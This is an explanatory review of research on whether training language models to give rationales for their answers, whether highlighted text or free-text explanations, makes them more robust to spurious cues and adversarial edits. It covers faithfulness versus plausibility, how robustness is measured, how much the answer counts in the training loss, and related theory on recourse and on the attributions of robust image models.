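# Does training AI models to explain their answers make them more robust and trustworthy?

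## What counts as an explanation, as robustness and as a trade-off

Language models learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to classify new text, continue it or answer questions about it. They often give answers without reasons, and nobody can read the millions or billions of numbers used to calculate an answer as an argument. Researchers have therefore trained models to give a reason with each answer, either by marking the parts of the input that mattered or by writing a short justification. They hoped that people could check the reason before accepting the answer. They also hoped that models trained on human reasons would solve tasks roughly as people do, and rely less on coincidental patterns in the training data that usually lead to the right answer.

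Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this second idea in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They compared models trained on answers alone with models trained on answers plus human-written reasons. Adding the reasons improved robustness in some settings and reduced it in others, and they concluded that explainability "can come at the cost of robustness". Their experiments covered only one way of producing explanations and one kind of robustness, and the loss of robustness might be due to a flaw in a particular training method or might be unavoidable with any method.

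### Two kinds of rationale

Much of the evidence comes from a single task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one neutral pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The hypothesis may well be true, but the premise doesn't establish that the woman is the child's mother. The pair comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added an explanation written by crowd workers to each pair in an existing collection of 570,000.

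A rationale is the reason given for an answer, and it usually takes one of two forms. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human explanations, shows both for one natural language inference (NLI) item. In the premise, a race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track; in the hypothesis, the dog runs around his yard. The label is contradiction. An extractive rationale consists of words or sentences selected from the input, which here might be "track" and "yard". A free-text rationale is a new sentence, in this case "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." This sentence adds a fact that is in neither the premise nor the hypothesis, which is why free text suits tasks that need background knowledge.

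Extractive rationales have stricter rules. They should be compact, and they should be sufficient, meaning that the selected words alone support the answer. Some researchers also want them to be comprehensive, meaning that the remaining text no longer supports the answer once the selected words are removed. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that people collecting human rationales typically ask for compactness and sufficiency but not comprehensiveness. They also record a proposal to say "highlights" instead of "rationales", because "rationale" suggests human-like intent. "Rationale" is still in use, but it should not be taken to imply such intent.

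### Three orders of work

Models produce rationales in different orders, and the order determines what a rationale can do to the answer.

In select-then-predict systems, one component selects part of the input and a second component answers from that part alone. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) represents the selection as a mask *z*, a string of ones and zeros with one entry per word or sentence. The first component computes *z* from the input *x*. The second receives only the parts of *x* where *z* is one, so it never receives a misleading sentence marked zero. But the first component still processes the whole input, so a misleading sentence can still affect what it selects.

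Explain-then-answer systems write a free-text rationale before they answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this as drawing a rationale *z* from p(*z* | *x*) and then an answer *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *z*), so the answer can depend on both the input *x* and the rationale. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before answering, has the same form, although Sun points out that it was originally meant to improve performance, not to explain answers.

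Answer-then-explain systems reverse this order, drawing the answer from p(*y* | *x*) and then the rationale from p(*z* | *x*, *y*). Ross and colleagues used this order, with one model writing both parts (a self-rationalizing model). Because the model writes the answer first, the rationale cannot change it. The rationales can affect robustness only through training, where learning to write them alters the same parameters that produce the answers. Results for this order therefore may not apply when the rationale comes first.

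Camburu and colleagues made an early comparison of models that answer before giving a free-text explanation and models that explain first. Their answer-first model labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, and their best explanation-first system labelled 81.71% correctly. They also graded explanations by hand, counting only pairs with the right label, and found that 34.68% of the answer-first model's explanations were correct, compared with 64.27% of the explanation-first system's. The order can't be credited with the whole gap, because they chose the answer-first model for its label accuracy and the explanation-first system for how well it predicted human explanations. The explanation-first system also had an extra attention mechanism, and without it 49.8% of the explanations were correct. Better explanations went with slightly less accurate answers in this experiment, but it used ordinary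 test items and so didn't measure robustness.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale can be convincing and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. Its example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. Suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions, but the model actually relied on the defendant's postcode. The explanation is then plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would have named the postcode, and the judge would have found it much less convincing but far more useful.

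Training on human rationales does not close this gap. A crowd worker explaining an NLI pair records why a person would choose the label, and a model can learn to produce such sentences however it reaches the label itself. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, a text generator that learns from human explanations will tend towards plausibility, with no guarantee of faithfulness. The two properties also need different tests. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate a rationale or by checking its overlap with words that people marked. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. The usual alternative is to intervene, for instance by deleting the words in the rationale from the input and checking whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness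 is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, so they call for measuring it by degree.

### Kinds of robustness

Robustness in general means that performance holds up when conditions change. Which conditions change makes a great deal of difference.

A spurious cue is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. In NLI, for example, if every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually "entailment". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates this cue with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", where it gives the correct label. It gives the same label when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", where it is wrong. In MNLI, a standard NLI training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap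 rule and 261 that contradict it, so a model that learns the rule is rarely penalized for it in training. They then built a test set on which this rule and closely related ones give the wrong label for half the items. Four models of the period, all with high scores on the ordinary MNLI test, mostly got fewer than 10% of the misleading items right, when guessing would have given 50%. Robustness to spurious cues means staying accurate on such items. Ross and colleagues measured this kind of robustness, and high word overlap was also the feature most strongly associated with a label in their NLI training data.

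Spurious cues also explain some of the early enthusiasm for rationales. Camburu and colleagues trained a model that saw only the hypothesis and not the premise, so it could not be doing inference. It still labelled 66 of 100 test items correctly. A matching model that had to write explanations from the hypothesis alone got about 7 right. Explanations are evidently much harder to get right from surface patterns than labels are, but a model that learns to write them may still use those patterns for its labels.

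Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to avoid errors when someone alters the input to cause them. Chen and colleagues insert the sentence "The tea looks horrible" into a favourable beer review. The review is still favourable to the beer, but a model that reads the whole text may now call it negative. A distracting sentence is often enough to cause an error, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a pattern peculiar to the training data.

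Another kind of robustness concerns new domains, where the inputs are unaltered but come from a different source, as when a model trained on film reviews is tested on hotel reviews. The best evidence on how this relates to robustness to artificial changes comes from image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or adversarial alterations, often carried over little or not at all to naturally different photographs. Text may behave differently, but anyone who claims that rationales improve or harm "robustness" should still specify which kind. Results can also differ between tests of the same kind. Ross and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the effects of rationale training on their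 two outside test sets.

Explanation robustness means that when a small, irrelevant change to the input doesn't change the answer, it doesn't change the rationale either. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a rationale that does change as evidence against faithfulness. But a stable rationale is poor evidence of faithfulness. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), which measures how often the top-ranked word in an explanation flips, acknowledges that a model can be "stably misleading".

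Calibration is a separate property again: a calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time.

### The drop and the attacked score

Suppose a model answers 92% of ordinary test items correctly and 74% of attacked ones. After its developers retrain it to give rationales, it scores 78% and 70%. Whether it has become more robust depends on the measure, because the gap between the two scores has shrunk from 18 points to 8, but accuracy on attacked items has fallen by 4 points.

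The new version is more robust if we measure robustness by the drop, which is the clean score minus the attacked score and has shrunk from 18 points to 8. But the new version gets more attacked items wrong than the old one did, and many more ordinary items, so it is less robust by the attacked score itself. In the extreme case, a program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a drop of zero.

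In practice, a model can lose fewer points under attack than another model and still end up with a lower score. Chen and colleagues report that, on a question-answering test, an attack lowered an ordinary model's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 87.2 to 59.1, a loss of 28.1 points. The same attack lowered the score of one of their select-then-predict models from 77.1 to 56.5, a loss of 20.6 points.

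There is a respectable case for the drop all the same. Taori and colleagues compare a model that goes from 80% to 75% on a changed test set with one that goes from 90% to 76%, and they call the first more robust. Their reason is that models which do better on the ordinary test tend to do better on the changed one too, so a raw score on the changed test largely measures general ability over again. They propose two quantities to separate the effects:

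- Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the changed test minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean score typically reach there.
- Relative robustness is the model's accuracy on the changed test minus that of the same model before the intervention.

If ordinary models with a clean score of 78% typically score 62% under attack, the retrained model in the invented example has an effective robustness of 70 − 62 = +8 points and a relative robustness of 70 − 74 = −4. Taori and colleagues call an intervention useful only if both are positive, so this one fails. That standard seems right. The drop gives some evidence of whether rationales changed how a model solves the task, but effective robustness gives better evidence, and anyone who has to deploy the model under attack needs the attacked score. Reporting the drop alone is therefore inadequate for both purposes.

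### What "trade-off" can mean

On the modest reading, a trade-off means that one training recipe, applied to a given model and dataset, lowers robustness. A controlled comparison can establish this by training the same model on the same examples with and without rationales, and repeating with different random starting points. Ross and colleagues ran this kind of experiment, and they say they examined only the standard recipe, with the rationale after the answer. The harm might disappear with another recipe, and it might also depend on the task. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training on rationales sometimes lowers performance and sometimes raises reliability, that the two tend to change together, and that the difficulty of the task drives both changes. This does not look much like a trade-off between performance and reliability, though reliability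 in their sense is not robustness to spurious cues.

A stronger claim is that no available model is best on both robustness and quality of explanation. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on one quality while at least equalling them on the other. If a single model leads on both, there is no trade-off, but if several models share the frontier, choosing among them means giving up some of one quality for the other. Evidence for this claim has to come from a broad survey that scores many models on both qualities, not from a single experiment on one training recipe. The finding would also be provisional, because a later model could lead on both. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, calls for benchmarks that would map such a frontier across several desirable properties. His survey finds that improving either robustness or explainability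 can harm the other, but he set out to collect harmful interactions, and his examples mostly concern methods that explain a finished model from outside, not models that learn to give rationales. He also notes that adversarial training often makes the features of image models easier for people to interpret, but can make explanations less accurate for some other kinds of data.

The strongest claim is that the two goals conflict in principle, so that no model could ever fully achieve both. Only a proof from stated definitions can show this, no matter how many experiments fail. Fairness research has such proofs, which show that several common definitions of equal treatment between groups cannot all hold at once. Cresswell lists impossibility results of this sort among the things theorists still need to provide for trustworthy AI. A proof would apply only to the definitions it used, so a proof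 that faithful rationales and adversarial robustness exclude each other would not cover plausible rationales or robustness to spurious cues.

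## Theoretical reasons to expect help or harm

How a rationale can help or harm a model's answer depends on whether the model writes the rationale before or after the answer.

### How a rationale can reach the answer

Write *x* for the input, *y* for the answer and *r* for the rationale. The chain rule of probability gives two ways of splitting up the probability that a model outputs both *y* and *r*:

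- Answer first: p(*y*, *r* | *x*) = p(*y* | *x*) · p(*r* | *x*, *y*)
- Rationale first: p(*y*, *r* | *x*) = p(*r* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *r*)

Both equations hold for any probability distribution, so the order wouldn't matter for a model that had learned the joint distribution perfectly. Real models are imperfect, and they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *VCORE* (2025), a paper on training models to reproduce reasoning text, gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the input and the preceding tokens. An answer-first model therefore computes its answer from p(*y* | *x*), which does not include *r*, so the rationale cannot change the answer.

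Beam search is a small exception. This decoding method keeps several candidate texts and outputs the one with the highest total probability, so it can favour an answer because a very probable rationale follows it. Ross and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so this could not happen in their experiments.

That leaves training. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the joint probability, and it splits into a sum:

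−log p(*y*, *r* | *x*) = −log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*r* | *x*, *y*)

In a self-rationalizing model, the same parameters compute the answer and the rationale, so training that improves the rationales generally shifts the answers too. If separate parameters computed each, the rationale term would not depend on the answer's parameters, so training on rationales would not adjust them and the answers would stay unchanged. When the model gives its answer before its rationale, shared parameters are the only way that training on rationales can affect answers. Ross and colleagues chose this order because earlier work found that it performed better in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task.

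A rationale-first model has shared parameters as well, but here the rationale also affects the answer directly. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the rationales that the model might write:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*r* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *r*), summed over *r*

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model writes a sound rationale 80% of the time, and answers correctly 95% of the time after a sound rationale but only 30% of the time after an unsound one. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82%. An attack that halves the frequency of sound rationales lowers accuracy to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 56%, although the model uses its rationales as before. So when the rationale comes first, its quality can raise or lower the accuracy of the answer. The model might also learn to ignore its rationale, in which case p(*y* | *x*, *r*) equals p(*y* | *x*) and the order makes no difference.

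### Why rationales might help

The most common argument that training on explanations helps is that rationales direct a model to the evidence that humans use. This argument needs four premises. Human rationales must name the evidence that determines the label. A model that learns to produce them must represent that evidence internally. It must use this representation when it answers, and it must use it instead of spurious cues, not just in addition to them.

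The first two premises are plausible for natural language inference. To explain why "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge", a person has to mention who paid whom, and a model can't reliably produce such explanations from word overlap. The other two premises are less plausible. McCoy and colleagues' counts showed that training rarely penalizes a model for following the word-overlap rule, so the label part of the loss does little to change such a model. The model could learn to represent who paid whom for its explanations and still answer by counting shared words, since nothing in the loss directly penalizes this combination.

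A different argument applies to select-then-predict systems, where the predictor receives only the text selected as the rationale. If someone alters only words outside the selection, and the selection stays the same, the predictor receives the same text and must give the same answer. This guarantee fails if the misleading text changes the selection, and it covers only misleading material that the selector can separate from the evidence. The selector can drop "The tea looks horrible" from a beer review without losing anything, but it can't drop the word overlap from the sentences about the judge and the actor, because the predictor needs the overlapping words to decide the label. On this argument, selection should help more against inserted distractions than against the spurious cues that Ross and colleagues studied.

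Rationales might also help by regularizing the model, which means keeping it from fitting accidental details of its training data, largely regardless of their content. Far fewer settings of a model's parameters fit a thousand labels and their explanations than fit the labels alone. Ross and colleagues point out that if rationales work this way, even those that explain very little should improve robustness, which is why researchers have tried training on shuffled rationales and on random tokens. On this account, the benefit should also be largest when training data are scarce, because many different parameter settings fit a small set of labels.

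Even if training on explanations reduces overfitting, the model may still rely on spurious cues, or even rely on them more. A spurious cue holds across most of the training set, not just in a few examples, and is often simpler than the real task.

### When explanation data can help

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, offer a general framework for arguments of this kind. They count as an explanation whatever a person might reply to the question of why item *x* has label *y*. They describe training as a search for the most probable parameters θ given the inputs *X* and the labels *Y*:

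p(θ | *X*, *Y*) ∝ p(*Y* | *X*, θ) · p(θ)

Explanations can serve as targets, inputs or priors. As targets, they are part of the output *Y* that the model has to produce. As inputs, they are part of *X*, the information the model receives when it answers. As priors, they shape p(θ), which favours some models over others before the labels are taken into account, for instance by penalizing a model that gives weight to words outside the explanation.

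In principle, the same information can have the same effect in any of these roles. Hase and Bansal illustrate this with a student who fits a straight line to some data points. A teacher can move the student's estimate of the slope to any value, either by adding one data point with an invented label or by changing the prior.

Each role has its own problem in practice. Self-rationalizing models use explanations as targets. Hase and Bansal report that earlier studies of this approach, including one of their own, found no improvement in accuracy. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without doing the task any better or worse. Explanations used as inputs are usually missing for new items, and those that people have written for natural language inference tend to give away the label. Using explanations as priors requires a rule that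 turns each explanation into a preference among models, and there is no obvious way to do this for a sentence such as "Not all babies are blonde".

Hase and Bansal preferred to use explanations as inputs, and when an item had no explanation, they retrieved explanations of other items from the training set. They built an artificial task to find out when this works. Each item is a sequence of 20 integers, and its label depends on whether one integer occurs more often than another, such as more 80s than 40s. The first two integers in the sequence determine which pair to compare. The first is an index whose explanation lists two pairs, and the second is a 1 or a 2 that selects one of them.

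With 5,000 training items and 500 different indexes, models without explanations stayed below 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Models with retrieved explanations exceeded 98%. With ten times as many items, models without explanations reached only 87%, so explanations can improve accuracy more than a large amount of extra data does.

Hase and Bansal then tried the same method on real data, using e-SNLI and two datasets where the task is to identify how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. They found no statistically significant improvement on any of the three, at any training set size. On the full e-SNLI data, accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.41%, which is within the margin of error.

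They suggest that at least one of six conditions must have failed. Three of these concern retrieval: some easily computed feature has to link explanations to new items, and the classifier and the retriever must each reach a reasonable quality before the other begins training. The rest seem to apply to any use of explanations:

- The model can infer something relevant from the explanation and the input together that it infers less well from the input alone.
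- Explanations of some items are relevant to others.
- The model knows, or can discover, the right interpretation of the explanations.

The condition about new information may not hold for a capable model. If the model has already learned from its pretraining text that race tracks are not found in people's yards, an explanation that mentions this adds nothing.

In one experiment on spurious cues, Hase and Bansal arranged the training data so that the pair of integers that determined the label always agreed with the other pair, which made the other pair a perfect spurious cue. They supplied the relevant explanations by an ideal retrieval rule, so poor retrieval could not explain a failure. On test items where the two pairs agreed only half the time, the models reached about 75% accuracy. A model that answers "1" whenever either pair has the greater count would get this score, because it is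 always right when the pairs agree and right half the time when they disagree. Explanations that listed only the pair that mattered did not help, even when the pairs were uncorrelated in the training data. The models succeeded, with over 99% accuracy, only when the pairs were uncorrelated in the training data and the explanations listed both pairs.

A person would read two numbers offered as an explanation as an instruction to count those numbers, but the model just received two more integers at the end of a list of integers. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations can lead a model to choose a real feature over an equally predictive spurious one only if the model already knows how to interpret them. They expect large models to learn this in pretraining, and mention GPT-3's ability to follow written task descriptions. Their experiment used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is very small by current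 standards, so it doesn't rule out that current models would do better, but it does undermine the assumption that any model will interpret an explanation as a person would.

### Why rationales might harm

The simplest reason to expect harm is that a self-rationalizing model must learn to write as well as to answer, and that writing makes up most of the text. The usual loss, as *VCORE* defines it, is −log p(text | *x*) divided by the number of tokens, which gives every token the same weight. Ross and colleagues report an average length of 29 tokens for one set of human rationales, which explain why the right answer to a commonsense question is right. If the answer takes 2 tokens, the loss on such an example is

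loss = (sum over 2 answer tokens + sum over 29 rationale tokens) / 31

The answer therefore has 2/31 of the weight, or about 6%, compared with all of the weight when there is no rationale. Rationales that explain why the other options are wrong average 60 tokens, which reduces the answer's share to 2/62, or about 3%.

These percentages are the answer's share of the loss only if all tokens are equally hard to predict. As the model becomes more confident in its answers, the answer's share falls. If each answer token has a loss of 0.05 and each rationale token a loss of 1, the answer contributes 0.1 of a total loss of 29.1, or 0.3%.

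Ross and colleagues used a milder method. Each training item appeared twice, once with the answer alone and once with the answer followed by the rationale, so the 6% applies only to the copy with the rationale. Over both copies, 4 of the 33 tokens belong to answers, or 12%. They chose this method because training only on the copies with rationales gave worse accuracy and robustness in their first experiments. They suspect that those models overfitted to writing rationales. If they are right, diluting the answer does hurt performance.

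A small share of the loss need not do harm, however, because learning to explain might adjust the parameters in the same direction as learning to answer. A short calculation shows how much agreement is necessary. Let *g*ᵧ be the gradient of the average loss per answer token, and *g*ᵣ the gradient of the average loss per rationale token. A small training step of size η changes the answer loss by approximately

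−η · [ (2/31) |*g*ᵧ|² + (29/31) *g*ᵧ · *g*ᵣ ]

The answers get worse if the expression in brackets is negative, that is, if *g*ᵧ · *g*ᵣ is below −(2/29) |*g*ᵧ|². For gradients of equal length, this happens when the cosine of the angle between them is below −0.07 (an angle of 94 degrees or more), so even a slight conflict between explaining and answering makes the answers worse. If the answer and the rationale had equal weight, the cosine would have to fall below −1, which is impossible. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. The optimizers researchers use rescale their steps, but the dependence on the weights is similar.

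Developers of models that reason before answering have run into the same imbalance. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), on models for images and text, warns that the loss on the reasoning can outweigh the loss from a wrong answer, and it weights the reasoning and the answer separately. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) averages the loss over reasoning tokens and over answer tokens separately, then combines the two averages with weights 1 − λ and λ. It sets λ to 0.5, which in the example above would raise the answer's weight from 6% to 50%.

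Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, provide some evidence that the imbalance lowers accuracy. They trained five models either on all tokens or on the answer tokens alone, with the reasoning still present as context. Answer-only training gave clearly higher accuracy for four of the models and about the same for the fifth. But it also damaged the output format. One model's rate of correctly formatted responses on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 99.8% to 59.1%. They propose training on all tokens first and then on the answers alone. They report an average accuracy gain of more than 5%, but this figure matches relative gains in a composite score in which formatting counts for 30%, so it should not be read as a gain in accuracy alone. The tests also used ordinary items, on which a model could gain accuracy by relying more on spurious cues.

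Rationales can introduce new spurious patterns. In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a baby who tries out a guitar after playing with other toys, and the hypothesis is "A blonde baby." The label is neutral, and the human explanation is "Not all babies are blonde." Hase and Bansal note that the structure of e-SNLI explanations makes the label easy to infer. A model that writes its rationale first can learn to answer "neutral" after any sentence of the form "Not all X are Y". If a surface cue in the input determines which form of sentence the model writes, that cue still controls the answer, even though the explanation looks plausible.

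An answer-first model can use the same pattern in reverse. Once it has written the label, it can come close to a typical human explanation by choosing the sentence form that fits the label and filling in words from the input. This can remove much of the rationale loss without teaching the model what evidence supports the label, which weakens the hope that writing rationales forces a model to represent that evidence. *VCORE* also points out that model-written training rationales often contain hallucinated tokens, and a loss that weights all tokens equally trains the model to reproduce these along with the rest.

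For select-then-predict systems, the main worry is that selection discards useful information. The selected text is a function of the full text, so no predictor given only the selection can outperform the best possible predictor given the full text. It can do equally well if the selection contains everything relevant, but people who collect human rationales seldom ask for comprehensive ones. The lower clean score of Chen and colleagues' select-then-predict model is consistent with this worry, though the gap may have other causes.

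Discarding evidence can also affect robustness. Suppose a text contains three independent clues, each pointing to the right answer 80% of the time. A model that takes a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, and a model that selects one clue is right 80% of the time. If an attacker falsifies one clue at random, the voting model is right only when both other clues are right, which happens 64% of the time. The selecting model is always wrong if its own clue was falsified and is right 80% of the time otherwise, for an average of 53%. Selection therefore makes the model less robust on average, but it would make the model more robust against an attacker who could only tamper with clues the model ignores.

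### Robust models and recourse

Mathematical results on robustness and interpretability mostly concern explanations that someone derives from a finished model, not rationales that a model learns to write. They also concern adversarial robustness, and usually adversarial training, which minimizes the worst loss within a small region around each training input:

minimize over *w* the average of max loss(f(*x* + δ), *y*), where |δ| ≤ ε

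Here *w* stands for the model's weights, δ is the attacker's change to the input, and ε is the largest change the training guards against.

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, study how adversarial training affects recourse. Recourse is what a person would have to change to get a different decision from a model, such as earning more after being refused a loan. They represent it as a changed input *x* + ζ. Its cost is the length of ζ, and its validity is the probability that the changed input gets the desired decision.

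For linear models, they first show that the weights of the ordinary and the robust model differ by at most Δ = *N*η(*y*|*x*| + ε√*d*), where *N* is the number of passes through the training data, η the learning rate and *d* the number of input features. They then consider a standard method of finding recourse, which looks for an input with a score near the target and charges λ per unit of distance from the original. With |*w*| for the length of the ordinary model's weights, their bound is

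|cost for ordinary model − cost for robust model| ≤ λ · (2|*w*| + Δ) / (|*w*| · (|*w*| − Δ))

The proof assumes that both models start from the same weights and that λ is small. The bound is only meaningful if Δ is smaller than |*w*|. If |*w*| = 4 and λ = 0.1, the bound allows a difference in cost of 0.075 when Δ = 1 and 0.125 when Δ = 2. Δ increases with ε, so the bound allows a larger difference when adversarial training is stronger.

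But the bound limits only the size of the difference, so a robust model with a lower recourse cost would satisfy it equally well. The bound also never falls below 2λ/|*w*|, even at ε = 0, where the two models are identical and the true difference is zero. The claim that robust models increase recourse cost therefore depends on the experiments.

Those experiments used tabular data on 1,000 credit applicants, 48,842 adults with known incomes and 18,876 criminal defendants. Krishna and colleagues trained logistic regressions and neural networks with ε between 0 and 0.3. The cost of recourse rose with ε on all three datasets. Validity fell, reaching zero on average for models with ε above 0.2. Their theorem on validity holds only under a condition on the model's scores, which more than 90% of the test items met. The search for recourse also had limited resources, so zero validity means the methods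 found no working recourse within those limits, though some may have existed.

A simpler argument does establish that robustness and recourse conflict in principle. If a model's decision about a person stays the same under every change of size ε or less, that person can reverse it only with a change larger than ε. This conflict depends on measuring the attacker's changes and the applicant's changes in the same way, and it doesn't establish whether ordinary models let applicants reverse decisions with smaller changes in practice.

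For text, counting them in the same way would be a mistake. Inserting a single "not" should often reverse an answer, so a model should not be robust to every one-word change. Adversarial robustness for text sensibly means robustness to edits that preserve the correct answer, such as the remark about the tea, while recourse would be an edit that changes the correct answer. A model can resist all edits of the first kind and still respond to edits of the second. The conflict that Krishna and colleagues describe therefore does not automatically carry over to text. It carries over even less to rationales, which give grounds for a decision and need not include a way to reverse it.

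### Why robust image classifiers have clearer attributions

For image classifiers, robustness and interpretability often go together. An attribution scores each pixel's importance, usually using the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) starts from the observation that attributions for adversarially trained models are sharper and concentrate more on the object in the picture. One explanation is that adversarial training stops models from using features whose meaning changes under imperceptible alterations, so the features they still use are closer to what people can see.

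*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann et al., 2019) offers a geometric account. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, the gradients of robust models align more closely with the input image. The linear case shows why this could be so. For a classifier that takes the sign of *w* · *x*, the gradient is *w*, and the distance from *x* to the decision boundary is |*w* · *x*| / |*w*|. This distance equals the length of *x* times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between *w* and *x*. So for an image of a given length, the further it lies from the boundary, the more the gradient resembles the image or its negative. This is only an approximation for deep networks, because they are not linear.

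Wang and colleagues take the direction perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary as the standard for an attribution, since moving in that direction changes the classification soonest. Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient at the input, *x*′ the nearest point on the boundary and *n* the perpendicular direction there. Their first result is

|*n* − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *K* · |*x* − *x*′|

where *K* limits how fast the gradient can change near *x*. The result requires that this limit hold all the way to the boundary. It follows almost at once, because *n* is the gradient at *x*′, so the inequality only restates the limit. A further theorem concerns models that someone has smoothed by averaging their output over random noise, and in that case more noise brings the gradient closer to *n*. This theorem covers only networks with a single layer.

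The inequality assumes that the attributions are stable, and Wang and colleagues rely on earlier work to connect stable attributions with robust predictions. Robust training also increases |*x* − *x*′| by pushing the boundary further away, so the bound tightens only if *K* falls by more than the distance grows. Their measurements suggest that something like this happens. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance between the ordinary gradient and the gradient at the boundary was 8.48 for a standard model and 0.41 for one of the adversarially trained models. It was 2.25 and 1.61 for two models trained against a different type of attack.

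It is less certain how far this explains the clearer pictures. Closeness to the boundary direction correlated moderately with two measures of whether the attribution fell on the object (0.40 and 0.46), but barely with a third (0.07) and negatively with a fourth (−0.19). Wang and colleagues also obtained sharper attributions from non-robust models by calculating them from the nearby boundary. So developers can get clear attributions without adversarially training a model to be robust.

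Interpretability may not bring robustness either. In *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, Satkiewicz (2024) cites some evidence that models with visually meaningful gradients are somewhat robust, but argues from his own experiments that a model can be interpretable without being robust. He also built a network of about 5,000 parameters that he considers fully interpretable, and it kept about 92% accuracy under a strong attack without adversarial training. However, his main task was to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and he designed each layer around what he knew about the shapes of digits.

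Very little of this transfers directly to text. Pixels vary continuously, so a small step along the gradient gives another image, and a person can look at the gradient as a picture. Words are discrete, so a sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Researchers can calculate gradients with respect to the numerical vectors that represent words, but such a gradient can't meaningfully look like the sentence. A rationale that a model has learned to write also need not reflect the model's gradients.

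### Decision trees and well-separated data

In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) study whether interpretability and robustness are compatible in models that people can read directly. A decision tree classifies an item through a series of simple tests, such as whether an income exceeds a threshold, and a small tree serves as its own explanation. Moshkovitz et al. assume that the data are well separated, meaning that items with different labels are at least some minimum distance apart.

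An example with one feature shows why separation helps. Suppose that everyone who repaid a loan had an income at least 2*r* above that of everyone who defaulted. A decision tree with one question, whether income is above the midpoint of the gap, classifies all of these people correctly, even if someone changes any of their incomes by less than *r*. The tree is therefore accurate and robust, and it is easy to read. With many features, a tree may need many more questions to be as accurate and robust, which would make it harder to read.

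Text violates the separation assumption if the features are words. "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" contain the same words, but only the first implies that the actor paid the judge. A tree that checks which words occur cannot tell them apart. A tree that checks who paid whom could do so easily, but another component would first have to extract that information from the sentence. Satkiewicz objects to many supposedly interpretable image models on the same ground: they rely on an ordinary neural network to produce their features, so they inherit its vulnerability to attack.

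## Experiments with highlighted text as the explanation

Most experiments with highlighted text use one of two training methods. Select-then-predict trains a model to select part of the text and then answer from that part alone. Attention steering lets a model process the whole text but trains it to give more weight to the words that people highlighted. Most of this work dates from 2021 to 2024. Nearly all of it, including a study from 2026, used BERT and related language models, which classify text and are very small by current standards.

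### How a selector learns

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) traces select-then-predict models to a 2016 design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola. Later versions keep its structure, in which a selector gives each word or sentence in the input *x* a probability of belonging to the rationale. These probabilities determine the mask *z*, and the predictor answers from *z* ⊙ *x*, the input with all unselected text blanked out.

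Training data usually contain labels but no marked evidence, so the selector has to learn from the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor does better when it receives a certain word, training raises the probability of selecting that word. On its own this would allow the selector to select everything, so developers add a penalty. The main model that Chen and colleagues tested minimizes

loss = average over *z* of [−log p(*y* | *z* ⊙ *x*)] + β · KL(p(*z* | *x*) || p(*z*))

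p(*z*) is a fixed distribution that selects a preset share of the text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selector differs from p(*z*), and β is the weight of this penalty. When people have marked the evidence, a third term penalizes the selector for giving the marked text a low probability.

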